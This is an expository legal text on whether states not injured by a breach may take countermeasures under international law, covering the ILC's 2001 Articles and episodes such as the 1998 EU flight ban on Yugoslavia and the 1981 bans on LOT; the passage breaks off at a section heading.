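# Countermeasures by non-injured states under international law

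## State responsibility, countermeasures and who may take them

A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily breach a state's obligations to another state, but which international law excuses because the other state broke the law first and the act aims to bring it back into compliance. For instance, if a government breaches an aviation treaty by shutting a foreign airline out of its airports, the airline's home state may shut out that government's airline for as long as the breach lasts. Lawyers have long accepted that the state injured by a breach may take countermeasures, but they disagree about whether other states may. A government that commits genocide against its own citizens may injure no other state in the ordinary sense, and a party that breaks a treaty protecting a common good may leave no other party worse off than the rest. Countermeasures taken by states that were not themselves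 injured are called third-party countermeasures (many writers say "collective countermeasures"). Western sanctions have raised the question of whether the law allows them since the 1970s, and the freezing of Russia's central bank reserves raised it again in 2022. The members of any treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, would face the same question as soon as one of them breached the treaty.

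Most of the vocabulary comes from the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (the 2001 Articles). The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of 34 experts that codifies and develops international law, drafted them. The 2001 Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely use them as a statement of the law. The ILC's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) contains the reasons for each article and most of the examples.

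### Breach, attribution and responsibility

The 2001 Articles deal with what follows when a state breaches an international obligation. They contain almost none of the obligations themselves, which come from treaties and custom. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation binding on it at the time.

Attribution means treating people's conduct as the act of a state. The conduct of ministries, courts, parliaments, armies and local governments counts as the state's own, even when an official exceeds his authority. The conduct of private persons, including companies, counts only in limited cases, chiefly when the state instructs, directs or controls them, or later adopts their conduct as its own. A treaty can also oblige each government to prevent private misconduct, and a government that fails to do so is then in breach.

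A state can breach an international obligation without causing damage or intending harm, unless the rule in question requires either. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact it is in breach, and the other parties don't have to show that they lost anything. A breach can be an omission as well as an action. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn passing ships. A state also cannot excuse a breach by arguing that its own law allowed or required the conduct.

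A state that commits a wrongful act (the "responsible state") is responsible for it without anyone having to declare so. It must stop the act if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where circumstances call for them, and make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying for the rest, and acknowledging the wrong where neither is enough. A countermeasure is lawful only if its purpose is to induce the responsible state to perform these duties.

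### Retorsion, countermeasures and the Security Council

Responses to a breach of international law include retorsion and countermeasures. Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as recalling an ambassador, ending voluntary aid or refusing to sell weapons. It would be lawful even if the target had done nothing wrong. A countermeasure would be unlawful but for the target's earlier breach. The distinction depends on whether the measure breaches the acting state's obligations, regardless of how much harm it does. Ending a voluntary aid programme may severely damage a poor country's budget and still be retorsion, while closing a single air route in breach of a treaty requires a legal justification. The everyday word "sanction" covers both, so calling a measure a sanction does not establish whether it is lawful.

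In *Countermeasures*, an Oxford Bibliographies entry, Alcaide Fernández traces this kind of self-help to medieval Europe, where private persons retaliated on their own account until rulers reserved the power to license reprisals. Reprisals between states long included the use of armed force. The UN Charter of 1945 is generally thought to have outlawed armed reprisals in peacetime, and "countermeasure", a term that became common only in the late 1970s, now refers to the non-forcible kind.

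A countermeasure also differs from terminating or suspending a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets parties terminate or suspend a treaty, and with it their obligations, after a material breach of that treaty. A state taking countermeasures leaves the treaty in force and temporarily withholds performance. It can also withhold performance of a different treaty from the one the other state breached, which treaty law on breach does not allow.

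Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order every UN member to cut trade, finance or transport links, and it can authorise force. Members must carry out these orders, and their Charter duties prevail over their duties under other treaties. A state that freezes assets on the Council's orders therefore does not need to justify the freeze as a countermeasure. But such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In practice, the Council cannot order measures against a permanent member or against a state that a permanent member is determined to protect.

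This is the main reason states look elsewhere. *Countermeasures of Others*, an article on when states may collaborate in countermeasures, links the recent interest in the subject to "the inadequacies of the UN's collective security system". The veto gives states a motive to act but not a legal ground for doing so. One can argue with equal logic that the Charter's founders gave five states the power to block collective coercion and that unilateral coercion by a large group of states gets round that power. Which view is right depends on what the law of countermeasures permits, and that law starts with the injured state.

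### The conditions in Articles 49 to 53

Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only to induce the wrongdoer to meet its duties to stop the breach and make reparation, not to punish it. The target must therefore be able to do something to get the measure lifted, so an embargo meant only to punish a government for a past breach is not allowed. Countermeasures may continue after the breach has ended if reparation is still outstanding. Otherwise a state could avoid them by stopping just before its victim reacted.

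There must also have been an actual breach. A state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken view of the facts or the law commits a wrongful act itself, even if it acts in good faith. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, notes suggestions that good faith might at most mitigate the state's responsibility. The measure must be aimed only at the wrongdoer, because it excuses only the breach of obligations owed to that state. If the injured state blocks a canal to the wrongdoer's ships and so breaks a promise of passage to a neutral neighbour, it is responsible to the neighbour for that breach. Mere side effects do not create this responsibility, so a trading company that goes bankrupt because its government has suspended a trade agreement has no complaint on this ground.

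Article 49 also requires that countermeasures allow normal relations to resume "as far as possible". Freezing a bank account, for example, is much easier to undo than blowing up a power station. The words "as far as possible" matter because even a brief suspension of flights costs an airline revenue it cannot recover. The Chatham House paper interprets the article as requiring a state to choose an effective measure with reversible effects if one is available, but not necessarily the most reversible one. According to the ILC's commentary, irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

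Article 50 lists obligations that countermeasures may not affect, however grave the breach. The first is the ban on the threat or use of force. A state may not bomb a facility, or threaten to, as a countermeasure against whatever happens inside it. The recognised grounds for using force are self-defence against an armed attack and authorisation by the Security Council, and treaty violations, however many, do not create another. Countermeasures also may not affect the protection of fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules against reprisals, or other peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot depart from even by agreement. The meaning of "fundamental" is disputed. Dias argues that the label matters little, and that a countermeasure is impermissible whenever it would violate any human rights obligation binding on the state that takes it.

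Article 50 also protects the channels through which a dispute might end. Diplomats and embassies remain inviolable, because diplomats would otherwise be, in the commentary's phrase, "resident hostages" for their government's conduct. Any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states also stays in force. Apart from Article 50, a treaty may restrict or exclude countermeasures on the matters it covers. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, need its authorisation before they suspend trade concessions in response to a breach of WTO agreements.

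Article 51 requires countermeasures to be proportionate, meaning commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake. Tribunals have applied this test both loosely and strictly. In the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration of 1978, France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded with an order against Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American response was harsher in financial terms, but the tribunal upheld it as not "clearly disproportionate" because the dispute also involved a principle found in US air agreements with many other countries. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river on its own. The International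 Court of Justice found this disproportionate because it had deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource, with continuing damage to the land along the banks.

A countermeasure need not be the same kind of act as the breach. A state may respond to an environmental violation with a trade measure, although proportionality is easier to show if the countermeasure is in the same field as the breach. A rule of strict reciprocity could not apply to every breach, since no state may answer torture with torture. The International Law Commission (2001) added, in a July 2001 draft of its commentary, that such a rule would "place a premium on outrages" that the victim could not commit in return.

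Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, then give notice that it has decided on countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights, typically asset freezes, because a government warned of a freeze could move its money first. Once the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, the injured state must suspend its measures, unless the wrongdoer obstructs the proceedings. The Security Council does not count as a court for this purpose.

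States may be bound by less of this procedure than the text suggests. Dias finds solid support for requiring a prior demand, and thinks a general public condemnation or a General Assembly resolution is enough to satisfy it. Support for a duty to give advance notice and offer talks is weaker, because several states have consistently rejected it as a strict rule. In its comments on the draft, the United States doubted most of the conditions other than necessity and proportionality.

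Under Article 53, countermeasures must end as soon as the wrongdoing state has complied. This rule follows from their purpose of inducing compliance, but it is also a useful test of a government's sincerity. A government that keeps its measures in place after the target has stopped the breach and made reparation had another aim from the start.

All these conditions respond to the worry that countermeasures let each state judge its own case and are far easier for strong states to use than for weak ones. During the drafting, some developing countries called countermeasures archaic and a weapon of powerful states. The Chatham House paper records, however, that most of them objected on policy grounds and few denied that the law allowed countermeasures. The worry is greater if uninjured states may also take them.

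### Injured and non-injured states

Older theories of responsibility assumed two parties. The Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti described a breach as creating something like a debt that the victim could claim from the wrongdoer. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal philosopher, started from coercion. In his theory, a breach authorised the victim to apply a sanction, which the wrongdoer could avoid by making reparation. Neither theory had an obvious role for third states.

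The *South West Africa* cases concerned the territory that is now Namibia. After the First World War, the League of Nations had entrusted it to South Africa under a mandate that required South Africa to promote the inhabitants' well-being. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, asked the International Court of Justice to declare that South Africa had violated the mandate, including by imposing apartheid. Neither state had suffered any loss or sought reparation. The Court dismissed the case in 1966 by the president's casting vote, after the judges split seven to seven. It held that the two states had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants, and that international law did not recognise a general right for any member of a community to sue in the public interest. The inhabitants could not sue either, because only states can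 bring cases before the Court.

Four years later the International Court of Justice changed its language in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Belgium had gone to the Court in 1958, and again in 1962, to claim reparation from Spain for harm to a power company in which Belgians held shares. It lost because the company was Canadian and any injury was to the company. But in paragraphs 33 and 34 of the judgment, the Court distinguished ordinary obligations, like those Belgium invoked, from those that a state owes to the international community as a whole. Given the importance of the rights involved, it wrote, "all States can be held to have a legal interest in their protection". The Court called these obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all", and gave as examples the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from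 slavery and racial discrimination.

The last item was the wrong that Ethiopia and Liberia had complained of, and many lawyers have read the passage as an apology for the 1966 *South West Africa* judgment. The decision did not depend on the passage, since Belgium's claim failed on other grounds, and the judges did not explain what a state could do with its legal interest. The ILC built on the passage thirty years later, and in its commentary it called Article 48 a "deliberate departure" from that judgment. The 2001 Articles therefore allow two classes of states to hold a wrongdoer to account.

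| | Injured state (Article 42) | Non-injured state (Article 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A state to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation individually; or, for an obligation owed to a group or to all states, one that the breach specially affects, or any of them if the breach radically changes every other state's position as to further performance | Any other state, if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to a group including it and for a collective interest, or to the international community as a whole |
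| What it may claim | Cessation, assurances against repetition, reparation for itself | Cessation, assurances against repetition, reparation for the injured state or other beneficiaries |
| Countermeasures | Yes, within Articles 49 to 53 | Article 54 leaves this open |

A host state whose police fail to stop a mob from storming an embassy breaches a duty it owes to the sending state individually. An unlawful discharge of oil on the high seas breaches a duty owed to many states, but only a state whose beaches are polluted is specially affected and therefore injured. Under a disarmament treaty, the commentary's standard example of interdependent obligations, each party performs only because the others do, so a serious breach can injure them all. Article 48 covers obligations owed to all parties to a treaty in their common interest (*erga omnes partes*) and those owed to the international community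 as a whole.

The boundary is unclear. Asada, in *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, a 2025 proposal for new work by the ILC, points out that the commentary uses nuclear-free-zone treaties to illustrate both articles. The classification matters because, if every party to a treaty is injured by its breach, every party may take ordinary countermeasures, and the dispute over countermeasures by non-injured states does not arise.

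The 2001 Articles and their commentary can be read either way on whether a state clearly outside Article 42 may take countermeasures. Article 49 refers to "an injured State", and the International Law Commission's commentary describes the list of claims in Article 48 as exhaustive; countermeasures are not on it. Yet the commentary also mentions taking countermeasures as one way to "invoke" another state's responsibility, which Article 48 entitles non-injured states to do. This is weak support for a right to take countermeasures, since the commentary elsewhere disclaims any attempt to regulate the matter. The answer has to come from customary law.

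### How custom forms

Custom is the part of international law that binds states without a treaty. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". For a custom to exist, states must act in a certain way, widely and with reasonable consistency, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Practice without it, such as heads of state greeting one another with a red carpet, is only habit or policy.

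The practice supporting a right to take third-party countermeasures would consist of non-injured states withholding performance of obligations they owe to a wrongdoer. Evidence that these states believed they had a legal right to do so is much harder to find. Governments announcing sanctions tend to cite values and solidarity, and often give no legal reason. Some rely on a different legal ground. A state that suspends an aid treaty and pleads a fundamental change of circumstances has relied on the law of treaties, so its conduct is poor evidence that it thought itself entitled to take countermeasures. Protests by other states that a measure is illegal count against the right. Their silence can count in its favour, but only if they knew of the measure and had some reason to object, and a government may also keep quiet because it is indifferent or afraid.

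Lawyers can therefore disagree in good faith about the same record. A lawyer who looks mainly at what states did will find more support for a right of non-injured states to take countermeasures than one who requires states to have claimed that right.

### An import ban, with and without a treaty

Suppose the government of state V is committing genocide within its own borders, and state A buys copper from V. None of the victims is a citizen of A. V owes all states a duty not to commit genocide, so A has a legal interest under Article 48 but is not an injured state under Article 42.

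In the first version, the two states have no trade treaty. General international law does not oblige any state to buy copper, so A can stop all imports immediately. Because this is retorsion, A need not make a demand first, give notice or keep the ban proportionate, and the ban would remain lawful even if the reports of genocide turned out to be false.

The same ban would be a breach if A had promised in a treaty to admit V's copper without restriction, and either side could end the treaty on twelve months' notice. A could still end its obligation lawfully by giving notice and admitting the copper for another year, or it could use a security exception if the treaty has one. It could not suspend the treaty for material breach, because V has complied with it. If A wants to impose the ban immediately and no exception applies, it must rely on the law of countermeasures to excuse the breach.

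If V had also seized A's cargoes in violation of the treaty, A would be an injured state. It could demand their return, announce a proportionate ban and lift it once V had returned them and paid for the loss. If A is responding only to the genocide, it must claim a right of third-party countermeasures. The ban can be lawful only if that right exists. Otherwise, A becomes the wrongdoer and V the injured state, and V may take countermeasures against A.

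Even if non-injured states have a right to take countermeasures, its conditions have to be adjusted. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with "the injury suffered", and A has suffered none. Proportionality would have to depend on the gravity of the genocide and the rights of its victims. And if forty states each impose a ban that is moderate on its own, somebody has to decide whether to judge each ban separately or to judge their combined effect on V.

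Real episodes are messier than this one, with several measures, several treaties and governments that explain themselves badly. Four questions sort the evidence in each:

1. What obligation was breached? If the target owed it to one state only, other states have no standing under Article 48 and the episode lies outside the debate.

2. Was the acting state injured? If so, it had the ordinary right to take countermeasures, and its conduct is no evidence about bystanders.

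3. Would its measure be unlawful without an excuse? The answer requires finding the particular treaty or customary rule that the measure infringed, and checking it for exceptions. Without such a rule the measure is retorsion, however severe.

4. What legal ground did it give, and how did others react? A state that breaks an obligation and openly claims a right to do so on behalf of others supplies both practice and *opinio juris*. One that breaks it and gives only moral reasons supplies the practice and leaves the belief to be inferred.

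## The 1998 flight ban on Yugoslavia and five earlier sanctions episodes

The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 54 lists six episodes between 1978 and 1998 in which states reacted to breaches of collective obligations without claiming an injury of their own. Lawyers on both sides of the debate over whether customary law permits third-party countermeasures usually begin with these six. The table shows which obligation the acting states disregarded in each episode and whether they needed an excuse. GATT is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade treaty that preceded the WTO.

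| Episode | Obligation disregarded | Unlawful without an excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 1978: US trade embargo | GATT rule against import and export bans | Yes, unless GATT's security exception applied |
| Poland, 1981: US and European bans on the airline LOT | Air services agreements; the American one required twelve months' notice | Yes, at least for the US |
| Soviet Union, 1981: US ban on the airline Aeroflot | Air services agreement requiring six months' notice | Disputed |
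| Argentina, 1982: import bans by the European Community, Australia, New Zealand and Canada | GATT; two European trade agreements requiring three and twelve months' notice | Yes for the two agreements, disputed for GATT |
| South Africa, 1986: US ban on South African Airways | Air services agreement requiring twelve months' notice | Yes |
| Iraq, 1990: US and European embargoes and asset freezes | No treaty identified; general rules protecting foreign state property | Probably for the freeze, but only until the Security Council ordered sanctions four days later |
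| Yugoslavia, 1998: European flight ban and asset freeze | Air services agreements, the British one requiring twelve months' notice; general rules protecting foreign state property | Yes for the flight ban, less clearly for the freeze |

Air services agreements appear in four of the rows because banning flights under them gives unusually clear evidence of a treaty breach, whereas embargoes and asset freezes are harder to classify. No airline has a general right to fly into another country. States grant each other landing rights by treaty, usually with a clause that lets either side end the treaty after a fixed period of notice. A government that bans the other side's airline without notice has therefore broken a specific article of the treaty, unless the treaty contains an exception.

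### Yugoslavia, 1998

In 1998, Yugoslav and Serbian forces killed civilians and burned villages in Kosovo, a Serbian province with an Albanian majority. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo in March, but Russia opposed economic measures. EU governments went further without the Council, agreeing in May to freeze funds that the Yugoslav and Serbian governments held abroad and in June to ban flights by Yugoslav airlines. A regulation of 7 September brought the flight ban into force. The state airline, JAT, had been flying to 17 EU cities 48 times a week, according to *Grounding Yugoslav Airlines* (Ciric 1998), an article in the Belgrade weekly *Vreme*. An adviser in the Yugoslav transport ministry said that EU routes made up 95 percent of JAT's business.

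The ban overrode bilateral treaties with Yugoslavia. Dawidowicz, in *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law*, lists the agreements of Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and adds those of Canada and the United States, which took similar measures. The best documented is the British agreement of 1959, which Katselli Proukaki describes in *The Problem of Enforcement in International Law*. The two governments had to try to negotiate any dispute about the agreement, and either could ask for arbitration if the talks failed. Under Article 17, either could end the agreement, but only twelve months after the other had received notice.

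Britain at first kept to Article 17. It gave notice and told Belgrade that JAT could continue its seven weekly flights for another year. The Foreign Office defended this decision in a confidential memo to other EU governments on 7 September, which soon leaked. According to The Independent's *Cook reviews 'unethical' policy on Serbia after EU outrage*, the Foreign Office argued that only "an injured state" may take reprisals. Because the victims in Kosovo were Yugoslavia's own nationals, EU members had no right to take reprisals on their behalf. Governments rarely state a view on this question so plainly, and Britain did so while its partners were pressing it to act.

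Germany, France and most other EU members had already cut off JAT's landing rights, The Independent reported, and the German foreign ministry accused Britain of breaching EU "solidarity". Greece, like Britain, cited its own agreement with Yugoslavia as a reason for delay. The European Commission was considering legal action against Britain when, on 16 September, Foreign Secretary Robin Cook gave way and banned the flights immediately. Butler (1998), in *Cook in Kosovo climbdown*, reported the official explanation that conditions in Kosovo were now bad enough to outweigh the duty to honour the agreement.

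In November, Cook wrote to a parliamentary committee that Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had forfeited the notice period "on moral and political grounds". In the same letter he described a balance between Britain's legal obligation under the agreement and "the need to bring Milosevic to comply with his obligations". Supporters of third-party countermeasures can fairly point to the second phrase, which is close to the purpose that Article 49 requires of a countermeasure. But Cook presented that need as a political consideration to weigh against the legal obligation. A government that thought the law excused its conduct would have said so, especially after its own officials had told the rest of the EU the opposite. The more natural reading is that Britain thought it was breaking the agreement and decided that Kosovo mattered more.

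No other excuse applies to the flight ban. It cannot have been retorsion, because Britain owed Yugoslavia a year's notice. The Security Council had ordered only an arms embargo, so Britain was not carrying out a Council decision. EU law may have obliged Britain to join the ban, but a duty to its EU partners could not release Britain from a promise to Yugoslavia, which was not a party to the EU treaties.

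JAT challenged the ban in Brussels, and in June 1999 the Court of Appeal upheld it, giving the legal reason that Cook had avoided. In the passage that Katselli Proukaki quotes, the judges found that the ban answered an earlier breach of international law, that this breach permitted countermeasures, that a demand to stop the breach had come first, and that the ban was proportionate and not of a kind that is always unlawful. This reasoning closely follows the conditions in Articles 49 to 52, but it does not address the disputed point of why Belgium, which Yugoslavia had not injured, could take countermeasures at all. The ruling is still some evidence of *opinio juris*, and better evidence than anything the EU governments said.

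Yugoslavia protested that the measures were "unlawful, unilateral and an example of the policy of discrimination". The Serbian prime minister, Mirko Marjanović, called the ban arrogant and an indirect form of support for terrorists in Kosovo, but he advised against grounding EU airlines in return because Yugoslavia would then commit the same offence. His government threatened instead to have the federal authorities stop taking back rejected asylum-seekers from Germany. Ciric also reports that JAT's director promised to seek arbitration and compensation, and that Yugoslavia lodged an objection with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. Yugoslavia thus treated the ban as an ordinary breach of treaty and itself as the injured state.

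The asset freeze is weaker evidence because some of the governments that joined it may have believed that they were breaking no obligation and so needed no justification. Britain applied the freeze without raising the objection it had raised to the flight ban, although the reasoning in the Foreign Office memo covered both. Katselli Proukaki finds this inconsistent, because she regards any freeze of a foreign state's property as a breach of general international law unless it is justified. She may well be right about the law, but governments had no article or notice period to look up.

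The EU suspended the flight ban from 22 March 2000, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of the British parliament. Yugoslav forces had left Kosovo nine months earlier. Unless the EU was still waiting for reparation, this delay is hard to reconcile with Article 53, which requires countermeasures to end when the wrongdoer complies.

### Poland and the Soviet Union, 1981

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law, then suppressed demonstrations and interned many dissidents. The United States held the Soviet Union partly responsible and took measures against both countries. Most of these measures were retorsion, because they broke no promise to either government. The United States withheld export credit insurance, opposed Polish membership of the International Monetary Fund and tightened export licences.

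The ban on LOT was different because the US-Polish air agreement of 1972 let either side withhold an airline's permission only on listed grounds, such as doubts about who owned the airline or its failure to follow local regulations. Domestic repression was not a listed ground. The agreement also required consultation before most suspensions and twelve months' notice of termination. The United States suspended it on 26 December without consultation or notice, and LOT protested that this was a breach. In reply, the United States cited "exceedingly serious world events" and asserted that the president had authority to suspend such an agreement whether or not its terms allowed it. The president may have that authority under the US constitution, but that does not justify the suspension under international law.

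The Aeroflot case is a much weaker example, despite its similarity. The 1966 air agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required six months' notice, and the International Law Commission treats the suspension of Aeroflot's flights as a breach. But the agreement left the number and timing of flights to later arrangements, the last of which had expired in 1979. The United States argued that Aeroflot had since been flying its two weekly round trips at American discretion, so ending them breached no obligation. Katselli Proukaki replies that Aeroflot's operating permit had in effect extended the agreement. This argument is strained because the permit was an act of American law and the United States had promised no particular level of service after 1979. The ban on Aeroflot was quite possibly retorsion.

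It is also unclear which obligation Poland had breached. President Reagan cited the UN Charter without naming a provision. He also cited the Helsinki Final Act, an East-West declaration of 1975 that is not legally binding, and the Gdańsk Agreement, a settlement between the Polish government and the leaders of the Solidarity movement. Mass internment may well violate basic human rights obligations that states owe to all other states. It is more doubtful that restrictions on trade unions do, and the United States did not distinguish between the two.

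Several European states also suspended LOT's landing rights. The Commission names Britain, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria, but France's inclusion is doubtful. Dawidowicz lists suspended agreements with Poland for the other four but none for France, which regarded martial law as an internal Polish matter. Those four suspensions strengthen the evidence of state practice, because at least the British and Swiss agreements had no clause allowing suspension. The European Community itself did much less. It stopped selling food to Poland on special terms and reduced imports from the Soviet Union by withdrawing a concession it had granted unilaterally.

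### South Africa, Uganda, Argentina and Iraq

South Africa's apartheid system breached obligations owed to all states on almost any view, which was less clear of Poland's conduct. In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over Reagan's veto. The Act ended South African Airways' landing rights at once, although the 1947 air agreement required a year's notice. The United States gave notice but revoked the airline's permit within days. The Security Council had recommended some sanctions the year before, but the ban on flights went beyond them.

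The ban was clearly unlawful unless a legal excuse applied. The Reagan administration had warned Congress that aviation sanctions would violate the agreement and that the United States might have to go to arbitration and pay damages. The airline sued in an American court and lost, but the judges decided only that Congress had meant the Act to override the agreement in domestic law. Katselli Proukaki counts the episode as significant support for third-party countermeasures. It is significant as state practice, but it is evidence against a belief that such measures were lawful, because the administration, which was responsible for the country's foreign relations, expected the United States to be liable.

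The embargo on Uganda followed a similar course. In October 1978 Congress found that Idi Amin's government had committed genocide against Ugandans and banned most trade with the country. The United States and Uganda were both parties to GATT, whose Article XI prohibits import and export bans. Article XXI allows a party to take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. The United States did not invoke this exception, and Ugandan coffee posed little threat to American security. The State Department had warned Congress that boycotts were inconsistent with GATT's principles. The embargo resembled a countermeasure in one respect, because the president could lift the import ban once he certified that Uganda had stopped its gross violations of human rights. But the United States cited genocide as its reason for acting and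 never explained why genocide released it from its GATT obligations.

The European Community was formally more cautious towards the same regime in Uganda. The Commission said that the Community had to honour the Lomé Convention, its aid treaty with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, which had no human rights clause. The Community then redirected the aid, however, and Uganda received about 5 percent of what it was due.

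Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 produced more legal argument than any of the other cases. At Britain's request, the other members of the European Community, along with Australia, New Zealand and Canada, restricted trade with Argentina, and the Community banned all Argentine imports. It also suspended two agreements, on textiles and on mutton and lamb, without the required notice. In GATT, the Community, Australia and Canada defended the bans as an exercise of their "inherent rights", and said that Article XXI, GATT's security exception, reflected those rights. Spain, Brazil and other parties disputed that the exception covered the bans. The International Law Commission observes that, even if it did, it could not excuse the breach of separate agreements that contained no such exception.

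Collective self-defence is a better rival explanation here. Article 51 of the UN Charter describes self-defence as an "inherent" right, Argentina had attacked British territory, and Britain had asked for help. Two contemporary scholars, Pieter Jan Kuyper and Elisabeth Zoller, explained the measures this way. Kuyper also preferred this explanation because it kept the Community from setting itself up as a minor policeman of the world. However, none of the governments mentioned self-defence in the GATT debates, and Dawidowicz takes the "inherent rights" to include a customary right to third-party countermeasures. The phrase can be read either way, and the governments may have chosen it for that reason.

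Other statements from 1982 better support the right. Belgium, speaking for the Community in the Security Council, affirmed that individual states may take peaceful coercive measures outside the UN after a grave breach of the Charter. West Germany suspended its air agreement with Argentina and claimed a general right to do so, although the agreement did not provide for suspension. These two statements come closest to an open claim of right in the six episodes, although Belgium's wording also covers retorsion. States were less united in practice. Denmark doubted that the Community could use its trade powers for political ends and passed its own legislation instead, while Ireland and Italy declined to apply the measures. The United States also withdrew benefits from Argentina, but told other American states that it had not been obliged to provide them, which amounts to a claim of retorsion.

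The Iraqi case adds little. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United States imposed an embargo and froze Iraqi assets the same day. The European Community decided on similar measures on 4 August. On 6 August the Security Council ordered every state to impose sanctions, and the Community adopted its regulation two days later. An expected Council decision does not make earlier measures lawful, so the American freeze probably needed a legal excuse for those four days. But states had little reason to offer one, or to protest, when a binding order was so close. Kuwait had also consented to the measures, and the Council's resolution affirmed the right of collective self-defence. Katselli Proukaki notes that the acting states did not rely on self-defence. They did not claim a right to take countermeasures either.

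### Suriname and Yugoslavia: a different legal ground

In two other cases the acting governments did give a legal ground, but they relied on fundamental change of circumstances rather than countermeasures. This doctrine allows a state to withdraw from or suspend a treaty if a change in circumstances that were an essential basis of its consent radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform.

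The Netherlands had promised aid to Suriname, its former colony, in a 1975 treaty that had no suspension clause. When Suriname's military government cracked down on its opponents in December 1982, the Dutch suspended the treaty and called the human rights violations a fundamental change of circumstances. They also accused Suriname of breaching the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which both states were parties. Critics answered that respect for human rights had not been the basis of the aid treaty, and that the change had not transformed the Dutch obligation, which was still to pay money.

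The European Community made the same argument in November 1991, when it suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia during the wars that broke the country up. The agreement required six months' notice, and the Security Council had ordered only an arms embargo. The suspension restored customs duties on Yugoslav goods, including wine, and the firm Racke challenged them in court. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the suspension, reasoning that peace in Yugoslavia had been essential to an agreement meant to promote economic development there. The legal scholar Christine Chinkin doubts that the fighting radically changed the Community's own obligations, such as keeping tariffs on wine low, and her doubt seems justified.

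Katselli Proukaki infers from the weakness of these arguments that both suspensions were third-party countermeasures. This inference does not establish *opinio juris*, because a government's weak legal justification is not evidence that it believed in a different one. The Dutch and the Community could have pleaded countermeasures as an alternative, with no obvious disadvantage, but instead chose a doctrine with notoriously strict conditions. If anything, this suggests that their lawyers thought countermeasures harder to defend.

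### Who acted, and how consistently

Every state the Commission names as acting in the six episodes was Western, which limits their value as evidence of general custom. Dawidowicz (2015), in *Third-party countermeasures*, argues that the Commission underestimated the amount, consistency and geographical spread of practice. His catalogue adds many cases from before 2001. For example, the United States, Canada and New Zealand suspended fisheries agreements with the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, and six European states suspended air agreements with it after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. France suspended a military assistance agreement with the Central African Republic in 1979, after the regime killed 85 children protesting against school uniforms.

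These cases add to the body of state practice, but it remains largely Western. The most useful addition is the trade embargo that Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and other neighbours imposed on Burundi after a coup there in 1996. Burundi and the four named states were all parties to GATT, and the four did not invoke its security exception. Rwanda and Zaire also belonged with Burundi to a regional economic community whose founding treaty required three years' notice of withdrawal. Burundi protested that the embargo violated the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of African Unity. The episode shows that weaker states use such measures too, although neighbours that had to take in Burundi's refugees might have claimed to be injured themselves.

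Other cases should carry less weight as examples of countermeasures by non-injured states. Ghana relied on GATT's security exception for its embargo on Portugal over Portuguese colonial rule. The European Community cut off loans to Greece after the 1967 coup, but later justified this by citing a reference to human rights in the preamble to their association agreement. EU governments decided in 1995 to freeze Nigerian assets but never did, because the money had already moved to Swiss banks.

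Individual governments have also been inconsistent. Britain joined the bans on LOT in 1981 and on Argentine goods in 1982, then denied in 1998 that an uninjured state could take reprisals, and abandoned that position within days. Tanzania told the General Assembly's legal committee that countermeasures threatened small and weak states, yet by Dawidowicz's count it has taken third-party countermeasures against four countries. He attributes such contradictions to foreign policy, since governments prefer not to name the legal basis of coercion. He argues that the concept of third-party countermeasures is still needed to explain what they did, because they relied on its rationale and had no other justification available.

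That argument depends on the assumption that states which broke their treaties believed they had some justification. This is a reasonable guess for most of the cases, because governments seldom deliberately break the law and then say nothing. But it is wrong for the two best-documented cases, in which American officials in 1986 and British officials in 1998 concluded that an immediate ban would breach the relevant air agreement, and their governments imposed one anyway.

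## How the International Law Commission wrote and withdrew a right of third-party countermeasures

In 2000 the International Law Commission drafted an article that gave non-injured states a right to take countermeasures. In 2001 it replaced that article with one that neither grants nor denies the right. The period between the two versions matters because the Commission had asked governments to discuss the question directly, which they rarely do.

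### From "international crimes" to serious breaches

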